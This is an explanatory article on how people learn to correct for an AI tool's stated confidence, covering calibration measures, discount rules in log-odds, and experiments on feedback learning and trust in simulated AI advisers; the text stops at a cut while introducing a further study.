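# How people learn to discount AI confidence, and what happens when the AI changes

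## Stated confidence, calibration and the discount rule

A reviewer checks the figures that an AI tool extracts from invoices. The tool shows a confidence level next to each figure, and after some months the reviewer has noticed that only about 75% of the figures marked "90% sure" turn out to be right. So she now reads 90% as 75%. Nobody taught her this rule and she has never written it down, but she uses it to decide which invoices to open and which to let through.

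Researchers have only recently begun to study directly how people learn corrections of this sort for AI systems. Their work draws on older research on human forecasters and advisers, on medical statistics, and on the testing of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. These fields use different words for much the same things, so the terms need defining first.

### Confidence in numbers and in words

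Stated confidence is how sure the AI says or shows it is of an answer. It can be a number. In the typical setup that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, the model receives a question, writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, and then writes a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the answer is correct. The model generates this number as text, just as it generates the answer. The number can differ from the internal probabilities the model uses to generate text, and it can match the model's real accuracy less closely than those probabilities do.

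Stated confidence can also come in words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the probability scale. Ordinary readers have no such scale to consult. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed native speakers of seven languages answers with different hedges and asked for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in each. The average English interval ran from 39% to 61%. Japanese speakers read strong expressions of certainty as weaker than speakers of the other languages did. A correction for "probably" therefore has to start from a range, so the arithmetic below uses confidence stated as a number.

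### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated system is right on 90% of the answers it labels 90%, 70% of those it labels 70%, and so on. A system is overconfident where its answers are right less often than stated, and underconfident where they are right more often.

The calibration curve is the standard way to show how well stated confidence matches accuracy. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) describes the method, which psychologists devised decades earlier for human judges. Researchers collect many confidence statements about questions with known answers and group those with similar confidence. They then plot the proportion correct in each group against the group's average stated confidence. Points fall on the diagonal when calibration is perfect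 and below it when the statements are overconfident.

Suppose the reviewer had kept records of 200 answers (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to 10.5 points, and this sum is the expected calibration error, usually shortened to ECE. In general,

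ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where b runs over the groups, n_b is the number of answers in a group and N the number in total. It is the average gap between label and accuracy, with each group counting in proportion to its size. Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, a tool that was too modest by the same amounts would also score 10.5. For a person who has to correct the tool, the direction is most of what matters, so the curve is more use to her than the score.

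Even the calibration curve needs more data than people tend to have. In *Calibration*, a guide to checking medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise curve. The reviewer's ledger falls short of both minimums, with 131 right answers and 69 wrong ones, and a real reviewer would not have a ledger at all.

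### What a correction cannot repair

Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A system can have discrimination without calibration, or the reverse. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This system is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence labels don't help users decide which answers to check.

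The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC for the 200 invoices is 0.62, which is poor.

If the reviewer corrects the labels perfectly, reading 90% as 75%, 70% as 60%, and 50% as 50%, the calibration error falls from 10.5 to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because the correction doesn't reorder or split the groups. The 25 wrong answers in the top row still have the same confidence as the 75 right ones. Kumaran and colleagues note that a correction they apply to their own models also leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the rank order of the confidence values.

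A partial exception would be a tool that was right more often when it sounded less sure. A person who reversed its labels would gain discrimination, but only by using information the labels already contained. A reviewer can also add evidence of her own that the label leaves out, such as her knowledge that the tool misreads handwritten totals.

How much this limit matters depends on the task. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers, a user would have to discard 52% of the correct answers too. A reviewer who re-checks doubtful answers instead of discarding them would re-check many correct ones.

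Calibration still matters, because anyone who acts at a threshold, as reviewers do, needs the stated probability to be about right. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that predict ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on two million British patients. Their discrimination was almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. With the usual threshold of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second would select 206.

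### Three forms of discount rule

A discount rule is a person's learned mapping from the AI's stated confidence to the accuracy they expect. For example, they might expect 75% accuracy when the AI states 90% confidence. The form of the rule determines what they expect at other confidence levels. Despite its name, a discount rule can also adjust upward when the AI's stated confidence is too low.

The simplest discount rule subtracts a fixed number of points from the stated confidence. It is easy to apply mentally, but it gives impossible values near the ends of the scale. Subtracting 13 points from a 10% label gives an expected accuracy of minus 3%, and adding 13 points to correct an underconfident tool turns a 95% label into 108%.

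Working in log-odds avoids this. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They run from minus infinity to plus infinity, and any shift on that scale turns back into a probability between 0 and 1. The rule is a straight line:

expected log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, fitted this formula to the judgments of 200 people. They interpret b as baseline trust, which raises or lowers expected accuracy at every level of stated confidence, and w as sensitivity to stated confidence. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. If w = 0, stated confidence doesn't affect the accuracy they expect, and if w is negative, they expect less accuracy when the AI states more confidence.

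If b = −1 and w = 1, the rule subtracts 1 from the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 0.37. A label of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3.3 to 1, or about 77%. A label of 70% means odds of 2.33 to 1, which become 0.86 to 1, or about 46%. A person who instead subtracts 13 percentage points also gets 77% for the first answer, but gets 57% for the second. Someone who redoes any answer she thinks is more likely wrong than right would therefore redo the 70% answer under the log-odds rule but accept it under the subtraction rule.

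A third set of numbers makes the trouble plainer. The invoice records above happen to fit b = 0 and w = 0.5 almost exactly:

| Stated confidence | Minus 13 points | b = −1, w = 1 | b = 0, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| 70% | 57% | 46% | 60% |
| 50% | 37% | 27% | 50% |

All three rules convert a stated 90% to about 75%. A reviewer who has looked only at the 90% answers therefore can't tell which rule to use, and at the 50% label the rules differ by up to 23 points. Calling the tool "overconfident" can mean that its stated confidence is too high everywhere (b below zero) or that its labels are too extreme (w below one), and these need different corrections.

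A model can have both faults at once. Medical statisticians describe risk models with a closely related intercept and slope. Van Calster and colleagues report that a model for coronary artery disease had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, which means its estimates were too high overall and too extreme.

In this formula, b has little effect at the top of the scale. A label of 100% has infinite log-odds, so no finite b can change it, and b = −1 lowers 99.9% only to 99.7%. Someone whose tool is often wrong when it claims certainty needs a smaller w or a separate rule for the 100% label.

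The remaining, cruder form is to trust the system less in general. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had participants judge whether a simulated question-answering system was right and bet up to 10 cents on each judgment. One group saw five confidently wrong answers early on and afterwards bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw such answers. The bets fell at both low and high confidence levels. In a version with two kinds of question, errors on one kind lowered bets on that kind by nearly a cent and on the other by roughly half a cent.

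These bets are an imperfect measure of expected accuracy, since people were betting on their own verdict and could have bet heavily that the system was wrong. Participants also kept paying attention to the labels. When Dhuliawala and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the bets, a person's previous average bet carried the most weight, but the AI's confidence still carried about half as much. People seem to be able to distrust the system as a whole and still attend to its stated confidence. Complete blanket distrust, though, would mean expecting the same accuracy, say 60%, from every answer whatever its label, and so losing any help the labels gave in telling right answers from wrong ones.

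### Which statements the rule applies to

Rules of this kind can give inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation. Suppose the tool gives 70% to "the total is 410 euros", and so 30% to "the total is something else". With b = −1 and w = 1, the reviewer turns the 70% into 46%. The same formula would turn the 30% into 14%, so her two expectations would add up to 60% instead of 100%.

Kadane and Fischhoff proved this more generally. If the original probabilities are coherent, any correction that depends only on each probability's value and keeps them coherent must leave them unchanged. If exactly one of n equally likely outcomes must happen, each has probability 1/n. The correction treats equal probabilities equally, and the corrected probabilities must still add up to 1, so each stays at 1/n. By the same reasoning, the probability that one of any k of these outcomes happens stays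 at k/n.

A correction can avoid this problem if it depends on what the probability refers to. In their example, a forecaster predicts rain too often. It is sensible to change 80% rain and 20% dry into 70% and 30%, but not to change every 80% into 70%, whatever it refers to. A discount rule for AI answers also avoids the problem if the person applies it only to the claim "the answer the tool gave is right" and assigns the remaining probability to "it is wrong". The rule does not carry over directly to a tool that lists five possible diagnoses with a probability for each.

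### When a rule is fixed

A discount rule is fixed if a person applies it unchanged across topics, difficulty and model versions. All the forms above can be fixed or not. The reviewer's rule is fixed if she reads 90% as 75% on typed and handwritten invoices, on simple totals and complicated tax lines, and still does so after the supplier replaces the model behind the tool. It is no longer fixed if she uses different corrections for typed and handwritten pages, or starts over after an update. A person may well have a fixed rule without having decided to, because nothing on the screen shows that conditions have changed.

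### Neighbouring ideas

A discount rule is easy to confuse with the mistakes psychologists have named in how people treat machine advice, such as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines algorithm aversion as rejecting algorithmic recommendations in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. The invoice reviewer can apply a discount rule without being averse. If she would get only 70% of the figures right herself at the speed her job demands, an expected accuracy of 75% from the tool is a good reason to accept its answer.

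Automation bias is the opposite failing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Kahn and colleagues separate errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice. Both are failures of reliance, meaning what people do with an answer, and they can happen even when someone's discount rule is correct. For example, a tired reviewer may know that a stated 90% means 75% and still approve one answer after another.

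People also underweight advice from any source relative to their own opinion. Experimenters measure this by asking for an estimate, showing the adviser's estimate, and seeing how far the person moves. Someone who first guesses 200 kilometres, hears 300 and settles on 237 has moved 37% of the way. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, found that people moved an average of 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% for neutral quality and 48% for high quality. The percentage moved doesn't show whether a small movement reflects a low opinion of the adviser or a high opinion of oneself. A discount rule is an expectation about the AI's answers, so a person can hold one without having any view of the question.

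Finally, engineers can correct the confidence before anyone sees it. Temperature scaling, the method Kumaran and colleagues used, divides a model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They chose the constant that gave the smallest calibration error on 1,000 questions set aside for the purpose. On a question with two possible answers, a constant of 2 has the same effect as a reviewer's discount with b = 0 and w = 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) instead addresses how to train models to state confidence that matches their accuracy. An engineer's correction changes the label itself, so a reviewer who also adjusts her reading of it for the same bias corrects that bias twice.

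### A hard case

Suppose another reviewer double-checks every answer containing the word "certainly", but has no number in mind and could not say what b or w is. Does he have a discount rule?

If a user checks answers that contain "certainly", he may or may not be applying a discount rule, depending on why he checks. He may have found that these answers are wrong more often than the word suggests, and now expect about 80% of them to be right. That is a discount rule with one entry, for a word rather than a number, and it leads him to check. But he might believe these answers are almost always right and check them because colleagues pass anything that sounds certain straight to the customer, where a mistake has more serious consequences. His expected accuracy then matches the stated confidence, so he isn't discounting it. Or his manager may have put the word on a checklist, in which case he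 may have no expectation about accuracy at all.

His behaviour is the same in all of these cases, so watching him work won't show which one applies. It would help to ask him how many out of a hundred answers containing "certainly" he thinks are right, and how many out of a hundred containing "probably". He has a discount rule if his figure for "certainly" is lower than what he takes the word to claim, and is lower because of his experience with the tool. If his figure for "certainly" is also lower than his figure for "probably", the rule is inverted, with a negative w. Experimenters who record only whether people accept an answer face the same difficulty, since acceptance depends on both what people expect of the AI and what they stand to lose.

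## How people learn a correction from feedback

One way around that difficulty is to pay people for judging the AI, so that their answer has no other consequences. Li and Steyvers did this with their 200 participants, recruited online. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence label rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant answered "correct" or "wrong", learned at once whether that judgment was right, and earned a cent if it was. Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one had the same effect on pay, so the best policy was to say "correct" whenever the AI was more likely right than not.

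The dots were a cover story. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the animation gave no help. Participants could beat chance only by learning from the feedback how the labels related to correctness. The AI was right half the time, so always answering "correct" would score about 50%.

### Results in the four conditions

Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The standard version tended to label its right answers above 50% confidence and its wrong ones below 50%. The overconfident version shifted all the labels up, and the underconfident version shifted them down. The reversed version gave the high labels to its wrong answers.

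| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

When the AI was overconfident, participants trusted it too much at first. Their false-alarm rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers they judged correct, fell from 62% in the first ten trials to 19% in the last ten, when they still recognised 92% of its right answers. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which they could not have done just by trusting the AI less overall.

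Not all of this improvement was correction, though. In the standard condition, a person who answered "correct" when the confidence label was above 50% and "wrong" when it was below would have scored about 97% from the first trial, but participants scored 62%. They apparently had to discover that the labels were worth using, and their accuracy rose by 24 points as they did. Accuracy rose by 32 points in the overconfident condition, so much of that rise may have come from the same discovery.

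### Learning from prediction errors

To explain the improvement, Li and Steyvers took the straight-line rule described earlier and let its baseline trust b and sensitivity w change after every trial. The change depends on the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the person expected. If someone expects the AI to be right with probability 0.7 and it is right, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it is wrong, the error is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

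The idea that learning depends on surprise comes from research on animal conditioning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes experiments in which Leon Kamin trained rats on one cue until it fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats did not learn to associate the second cue with the outcome, even though the two occurred together, because the outcome no longer surprised them. The Rescorla–Wagner model turned this into a formula in which each outcome changes an expectation in proportion to how unexpected the outcome was.

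For confidence labels, the formula has two parts:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × (prediction error)

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × (prediction error) × (stated log-odds)

A learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a person adjusts after one surprise. Li and Steyvers allowed separate rates after right and wrong answers, which makes four rates for each participant. The direction in which w changes depends on the stated log-odds in the second line. A wrong answer lowers w when the label is above 50%, where the log-odds are positive, and raises it when the label is below 50%, where they are negative. It raises w in the second case because an AI that says 20% and turns out wrong has given a useful warning. At exactly 50%, the log-odds are zero and w does not change.

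Take a participant with b = 0.6 and w = 0.69, the estimated averages at the start of the experiment, who sees a label of 90%:

1. The label's log-odds are 2.20, so the expected log-odds are 0.6 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or an expected accuracy of 89%.
2. The AI is wrong. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. The fitted rates after a wrong answer in the overconfident condition were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. So b falls to 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19, and w falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.
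4. At the next 90% label, the expected log-odds are 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49, or about 82%.

A single error has lowered expected accuracy at the 90% label by seven points. At the 50% label, expected accuracy has dropped even more, from 65% to 55%, although the participant has learned nothing directly about answers with that label. This happens because one b applies to the whole scale. Using one b lets a person learn from few examples, but it would mislead them if the AI's faults were confined to one part of the scale.

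A right answer at 90% confidence has a smaller effect. The prediction error is 0.11, so the fitted rates of 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w raise the expectation from 89% to 92%.

The example is only an illustration, because participants almost never saw a wrong answer labeled 90%. The settings of the overconfident condition imply that about 97% of wrong answers were labeled between 30% and 70%, and fewer than one in 3,000 were labeled 90% or more. A typical wrong answer, labeled 50%, would lower b from 0.6 to 0.30 and leave w unchanged. Right answers were mostly labeled 80% and 90%, where the log-odds are large, so they raised w. Over 50 trials, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while w rose to between 2.7 and 2.9.

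### What participants had learned by the end

Those fitted values give an expected accuracy for every label, and the experiment's settings give the true accuracy. The last column below uses w = 2.8.

| Label, overconfident condition | AI actually right | Expected at the start | Expected after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | 65% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 71% | 32% |
| 70% | 26% | 77% | 62% |
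| 80% | 95% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 89% | 99% |

The fitted rule reproduces the participants' behaviour well. Under this rule, they would judge about 20% of wrong answers and 94% of right answers to be correct. The observed figures were 19% and 92%.

However, the AI's true accuracy jumps oddly from 26% to 95% between neighbouring labels. The AI was overconfident on average, with a mean stated confidence of about 68% when it was right half the time. But it was underconfident at 80% and 90%, where it was right more often than the labels indicated. Participants who learned well therefore came to trust a 90% label more than they had at the start. The invoice reviewer had to learn the opposite, that answers marked 90% are right only 75% of the time, and nobody in this experiment faced a problem like hers.

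A participant switches from "wrong" to "correct" at the label where expected accuracy passes 50%. At that label, b + w × (stated log-odds) = 0, so the stated log-odds are −b/w. Under overconfidence, the starting values put the switch near 30%, and the final values put it at about 66% (log-odds of 1.9/2.8 = 0.68). Participants had therefore moved most of the way to the best possible switch point, which lay halfway between the log-odds of typical right and wrong answers, at about 73% (Li and Steyvers give it as 0.75).

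In tasks of this kind, people commonly choose a cut-off less extreme than the optimal one, which Busemeyer and Myung (1992) call a robust finding in *An Adaptive Approach to Human Decision Making*. Here the shortfall mattered only for the 70% label, because labels came in steps of ten. That label appeared on about 6% of trials, and treating it as "correct" every time would have lowered a participant's overall accuracy by about three percentage points.

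When the AI was underconfident, the switch point hardly moved. The starting values put it near 30% and the final values put it at about 29%, while the best value was 27%. But baseline trust rose from 0.57 to 2.5, which Li and Steyvers interpret as participants learning that the AI was more accurate than it claimed. In their decisions, participants started with roughly the right switch point and learned to apply it more consistently.

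### When high confidence meant a wrong answer

The reversed condition was much harder. Participants began below chance, at 42%, because they took high confidence as a sign of accuracy. They averaged 69% by the end, but that average combines people who learned the reversal with people who didn't. Li and Steyvers classed participants as non-learners if they scored no more than 60% over the last 20 trials. In the reversed condition 44% were non-learners, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. The true share may be higher, since a person guessing at random has about a 13% chance of getting more than 12 out of 20 right and being classed as a learner.

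Those who learned ended with an average w of −2.15, so they expected less accuracy as stated confidence rose. The non-learners started with a positive w like everyone else but ended at 0.01, which means they came to treat the labels as uninformative. Ignoring the labels protects a person from being misled, but it also discards information that was very good in this case. People generally find it harder to learn that one quantity falls as another rises than that the two rise together, and 50 trials were too few for many participants to overcome that difficulty.

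Li and Steyvers attribute the split between learners and non-learners to different learning rates. After wrong answers, the learning rate for w was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. After right answers, the rates were 0.14 and 0.04. The rates for b were similar in both groups. These rates describe the difference more than they explain it, because the groups were formed from participants' scores and the rates were estimated from the same choices. A participant whose answers never come to follow the labels will get a low learning rate for w whatever the reason, including boredom. The rates do show that non-learners adjusted their general trust in the AI about as readily as learners did, and failed only to revise their interpretation of the labels.

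### A correction or a cut-off?

The labels of right and wrong answers overlapped so little that participants may not have needed to learn a correction. An ideal observer, who knew exactly how the labels were generated, could judge whether the AI was right with 97% accuracy. The labels had an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for the invoice tool. A participant in the overconfidence condition who learned only to trust labels of 80% or higher could score as well as the ideal observer without knowing how accurate the AI was at 60% or 90%.

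People can learn and move cut-offs on numbers that have nothing to do with confidence. In Healy and Kubovy (1977), *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, participants decided whether a five-digit number represented the height of a man or of a woman, and they shifted their cut-off in the right direction when one sex became more common. Busemeyer and Myung propose a simple way to find a cut-off without estimating how likely anything is, which they call hill climbing. The person moves the cut-off slightly in one direction, then moves it further that way if the payoff rises and turns back if it falls.

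The simplest version of this account, in which people use a single cut-off, is probably too strong. Kalish and Kruschke (1997), in *Decision Boundaries in One-Dimensional Categorization*, ran two experiments designed to detect a single cut-off and found strong evidence that most participants did not use one. People might instead remember cases, such as the 60s repeatedly turning out wrong and the 90s right. The labels could take only eleven values, so a rough memory for each would have been enough. Averaged over a group, remembered cases and shifting cut-offs could both produce a smooth curve much like the one Li and Steyvers fitted.

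The difference would show as soon as the stakes changed. Suppose that passing a wrong figure becomes nine times as bad as re-checking a right one. The reviewer should then accept only answers she thinks are at least 90% likely to be right. She can tell which labels still qualify if she has learned how accurate to expect each one to be, but if she has learned a cut-off that worked under the old stakes, she has to find a new one by trial and error. In the experiment the stakes never changed, and nobody asked participants for a percentage.

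The clean separation also made learning fast. A reviewer whose tool is right on 75% of its "90%" answers gets much weaker evidence. If she checks ten such answers, there is nearly a one in four chance that at least nine will be right and she will see no sign of overconfidence. With twenty answers, there is still a 9% chance that at least eighteen will be right. Fifty trials were plenty in the laboratory, but we can't tell from these results how many she would need.

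### How far to trust the learning model

The model predicted 75% of individual judgments, against 50% by chance. Li and Steyvers did not compare it with any other account of learning, so this shows that prediction-error learning can produce the observed pattern, but not that people learn this way.

*The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) compared models of learning in a related task. In the study, 25 people bet on whether a particular person or algorithm would correctly predict the movement of a financial asset. Each forecaster had a fixed accuracy that participants had to discover. A Bayesian model, which weighs each new result against the evidence so far, matched the bets better than several models based on prediction errors.

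The two accounts differ over how experience affects learning. A Bayesian learner who thinks the forecaster's accuracy is fixed adjusts less and less as evidence builds up. With a constant learning rate, the same surprise changes a person's estimate as much on the fiftieth trial as on the first. Rescorla–Wagner models keep only a single best estimate of the outcome, as *Predicting continuous outcomes* points out, and have no record of how much experience it is based on. People do seem to adjust less over time. In three experiments reported in *Confidence regulates feedback processing during human probabilistic learning*, participants who had grown sure of what they had learned changed their beliefs less after feedback and were less willing to pay for more of it. The longer people use an AI, then, the less feedback might change how much they discount its confidence.

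The separate learning rates deserve more doubt than the rest of the model. Li and Steyvers found that they changed with the condition:

| Fitted learning rate | Overconfident, AI right | Overconfident, AI wrong | Underconfident, AI right | Underconfident, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trust b | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Sensitivity w | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

They conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes, and that under overconfidence trust drops quickly after confident mistakes. But confident mistakes were rare in that condition, so the rate of 0.46 has to come almost entirely from errors at middling labels. The low rate of 0.05 for w may arise because wrong answers under overconfidence clustered around the 50% label, where the stated log-odds are close to zero and an error barely changes w whatever the learning rate. Right answers under underconfidence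 clustered there too, and the rate for w is also low for those answers. The data may therefore provide little information about these two rates.

Such estimates can be wrong even in larger datasets. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated people who learned equally from good and bad outcomes but tended to repeat their previous choices. They then fitted a standard model to the simulated choices. Although the model had a term for repetition, the fitted learning rates were unequal in nearly all of the ten experiments they imitated. The error was worst when each person completed few trials. Li and Steyvers had 50 trials per person and no term for repetition. Still, the tasks in the two studies differ enough that the same error need not have occurred, and a simple habit of repeating "correct" would not obviously make the rates flip between conditions.

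The flip also sets these results apart from most work on unequal learning. According to the review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, people usually give too much weight to outcomes that are pleasant or that confirm what they believed. The prediction errors in the confidence experiment concerned whether the AI was right, and a wrong AI answer was good news for any participant who had judged it wrong. So the findings may not conflict, but they don't support each other either.

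### Feedback when people have a view of their own

Participants in the dot task had no opinion about the answer, since a one-second glimpse of equal numbers of dots gave them no basis for one. Li and Steyvers list this among their limitations, along with the single short session and the immediate feedback. A reviewer who can read the invoice herself can form her own opinion, which is likely to affect what she learns about the tool.

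In the model that best fitted the bets in the asset task, participants revised their opinion of a forecaster twice on each trial, first when they saw whether the prediction agreed with their own view and again when they saw the outcome. The best way to learn a forecaster's fixed accuracy would have been to look only at the outcomes. Boorman and colleagues also found that participants judged algorithms more harshly than human forecasters. When participants agreed with a prediction, they gave an algorithm less credit than a person if the prediction came true and more blame if it proved false.

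Having a view of their own can also help people learn from feedback. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* cites earlier work finding that people learn more about advisers when they are more confident in the choice they are being advised on. A confident reviewer who disagrees with the tool can form an impression of it even without feedback, but that impression can only be as good as her own judgment.

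Feedback also changes a reviewer's confidence in herself. Le Denmat, Desender and Verguts (2026), in *Learning to be confident*, alternated blocks of mostly positive and mostly negative feedback on a visual task. People's confidence in their own answers rose and fell with the feedback, while their performance stayed the same. If a reviewer overrules the tool more often after a run of feedback, she may have learned something about the tool, or she may just have become surer of herself.

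### Matching the alarm

People learn a different kind of rule from alarms. A basic alarm has no confidence label, so its operator learns from experience how often it is false. In Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, about 90% of participants responded to about the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who expected 75% of the alarms to be true, for example, would respond to about 75% of them. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

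Psychologists use the term probability matching for a tendency to spread choices in proportion to their chances of reward, even when that lowers the total reward (Ellerby and Tunney, *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*). If 75% of alarms are true and the false ones look identical, someone who treats every alarm as true is right 75% of the time, while someone who treats a random 75% of them as true and the rest as false is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The second person has learned the alarms' reliability correctly but loses accuracy by matching her responses to it.

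Operators care about more than accuracy. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) had 125 people look for threats in images with an imperfect automated aid while also doing a tracking task that needed constant attention. They adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences separately from trial to trial, and their behaviour moved towards the best strategy Schuler could calculate. In the dissertation's later experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in spotting threats to give more attention to tracking. Schuler also pooled earlier studies and found that operators checked the underlying information more often when the automation was less reliable. A person who ignores a quarter of all alarms may therefore be matching their response rate to the aid's reliability, may be busy with another task, or may have checked the evidence and found nothing.

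Li and Steyvers also built matching into their model of the dot task, which affects how to read the fitted values. The model assumes that a participant who expects the AI to be right with probability 0.62 says "correct" on 62% of such trials. If she instead says "correct" every time she thinks it more likely than not, her answers will be fitted as if she were nearly certain, and her w will come out too high. We can't tell from the scores which of these people did, because with perfect knowledge of the overconfident AI, a matcher would score about 96% and someone who always chose the likelier answer about 97%.

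## Why people often fail to learn or apply a correction

Participants in the dot task found out after every judgment whether the AI had been right. Without this feedback, people tend to miss a bias in the AI's confidence altogether. In an online experiment, 126 people identified the city in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. After each first answer, an AI gave its own answer with a percentage confidence, and the participant could switch. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Participants judged ten photographs to get to know the AI, answered a survey about it, and then judged thirty more. They never learned which answers were right.

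Only about a quarter of people noticed that their AI was overconfident or underconfident. Compared with people who had a calibrated AI, those with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong answers, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones. Both groups gained less from the AI's help than people with the calibrated AI did.

Even full feedback might not have exposed the AI's bias, because over ten photographs an AI that claims 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time makes only one more mistake than its confidence implies. Without feedback, participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own, which were right about 65% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two would agree on about 51% of photographs, with both right on 46% (0.65 × 0.70) and both wrong in the same way on another 5%. This rate would be the same in all three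 groups. A participant who trusted her own judgment completely would therefore have called even the underconfident AI overconfident, since it claimed 60% confidence but agreed with her only about half the time.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of bad confidence labels. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% alone. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

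Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual way, though. They call a single piece of advice calibrated if it is right and highly confident, or wrong and unconfident. Every participant saw eight such pieces of advice, seven with the confidence labels reversed, and five with medium confidence, all from the same AI. Nobody could have learned a useful discount rule from this, because the labels were about as likely to mislead as to help, and participants got no feedback on outcomes. The 18-point gap measures how closely people followed the labels. They followed them so closely that when correct advice was labelled unconfident, they rejected it far more often than they accepted it. The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles.

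### Noticing overconfidence without correcting for it

Other experiments did show people how accurate their advisers were. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional human adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level. The adviser was either confident, averaging 95%, or unconfident, averaging 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the true weight each time. For the next five, the adviser gave advice without stating any confidence, and participants got no feedback.

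People rated advisers who had always been wrong as less credible if they had sounded confident (2.23 on a five-point scale) than if they hadn't (2.84). But the adviser's earlier confidence made no reliable difference to how much people used the advice, whether the adviser had been accurate or inaccurate. People moved 84% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards the advice of inaccurate ones.

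The design doesn't show that people see miscalibration and fail to act on it. An adviser who is always wrong deserves the same weight at 95% confidence as at 30%, so someone with a perfect discount rule would also have ignored the confidence. Stanciu and Fiser (2022) raised this objection in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* and ran an experiment that avoids it.

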